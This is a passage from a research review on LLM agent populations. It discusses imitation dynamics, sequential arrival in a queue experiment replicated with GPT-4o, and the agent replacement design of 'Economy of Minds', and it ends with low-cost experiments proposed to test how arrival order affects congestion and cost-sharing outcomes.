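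Willis and colleagues present the results as a guide to where imitation pushes a population, not as a forecast. Real users have habits and switching costs, and they seldom know how well a stranger's assistant is doing. The results depend on how strongly users favour success, although larger groups remained riskier. The strategies are also fixed, so an assistant can respond to earlier rounds but can't rethink its approach when a game goes badly.

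### Agents that arrive one after another

None of these experiments adds agents one at a time to a running population or compares arrival orders. But agents act in sequence in simulations of a queue experiment that Mirko Kremer and Laurens Debo published in 2016. Four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. Some know how good the product is, and the others can take a long wait as a sign of quality.

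*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) repeated this with GPT-4o and gave the agents random positions in the sequence. This keeps order from distorting the results, but the study did not set out to measure the effect of order. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that no model it tested reproduced all the findings from the human version. One possible reason is that early agents didn't behave in a way that later ones could learn from. Similarly, in a staged deployment, a newcomer that reads the state correctly could still learn little if the incumbents chose badly.

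In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents earn and spend money on shared tasks. Those that go bankrupt leave between tasks, and new agents replace them, with prompts adapted from those of rich or bankrupt agents. Since each arrival depends on earlier results and brings a different prompt, this design can't separate the effect of arrival order from the effect of better prompts.

The fixed-population experiments can show whether an agent responds well to the current state, which a newcomer also needs to do, but not whether an early choice locks later agents into a bad outcome. Replicator dynamics can't show this either, because the next change depends only on the current share of each strategy, not on the order in which agents arrived.

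Researchers could test the predictions directly without a large budget. They could place language-model agents in the earlier example, where one agent is flexible and the other is tied to a single server, and compare the total waits under both arrival orders with the predicted 4 and 2.5 seconds. They could then let the first agent choose again and see whether it moves. To test cost sharing, they could start with ten agents on the expensive link, open the cheap one, and see which link an eleventh agent chooses.
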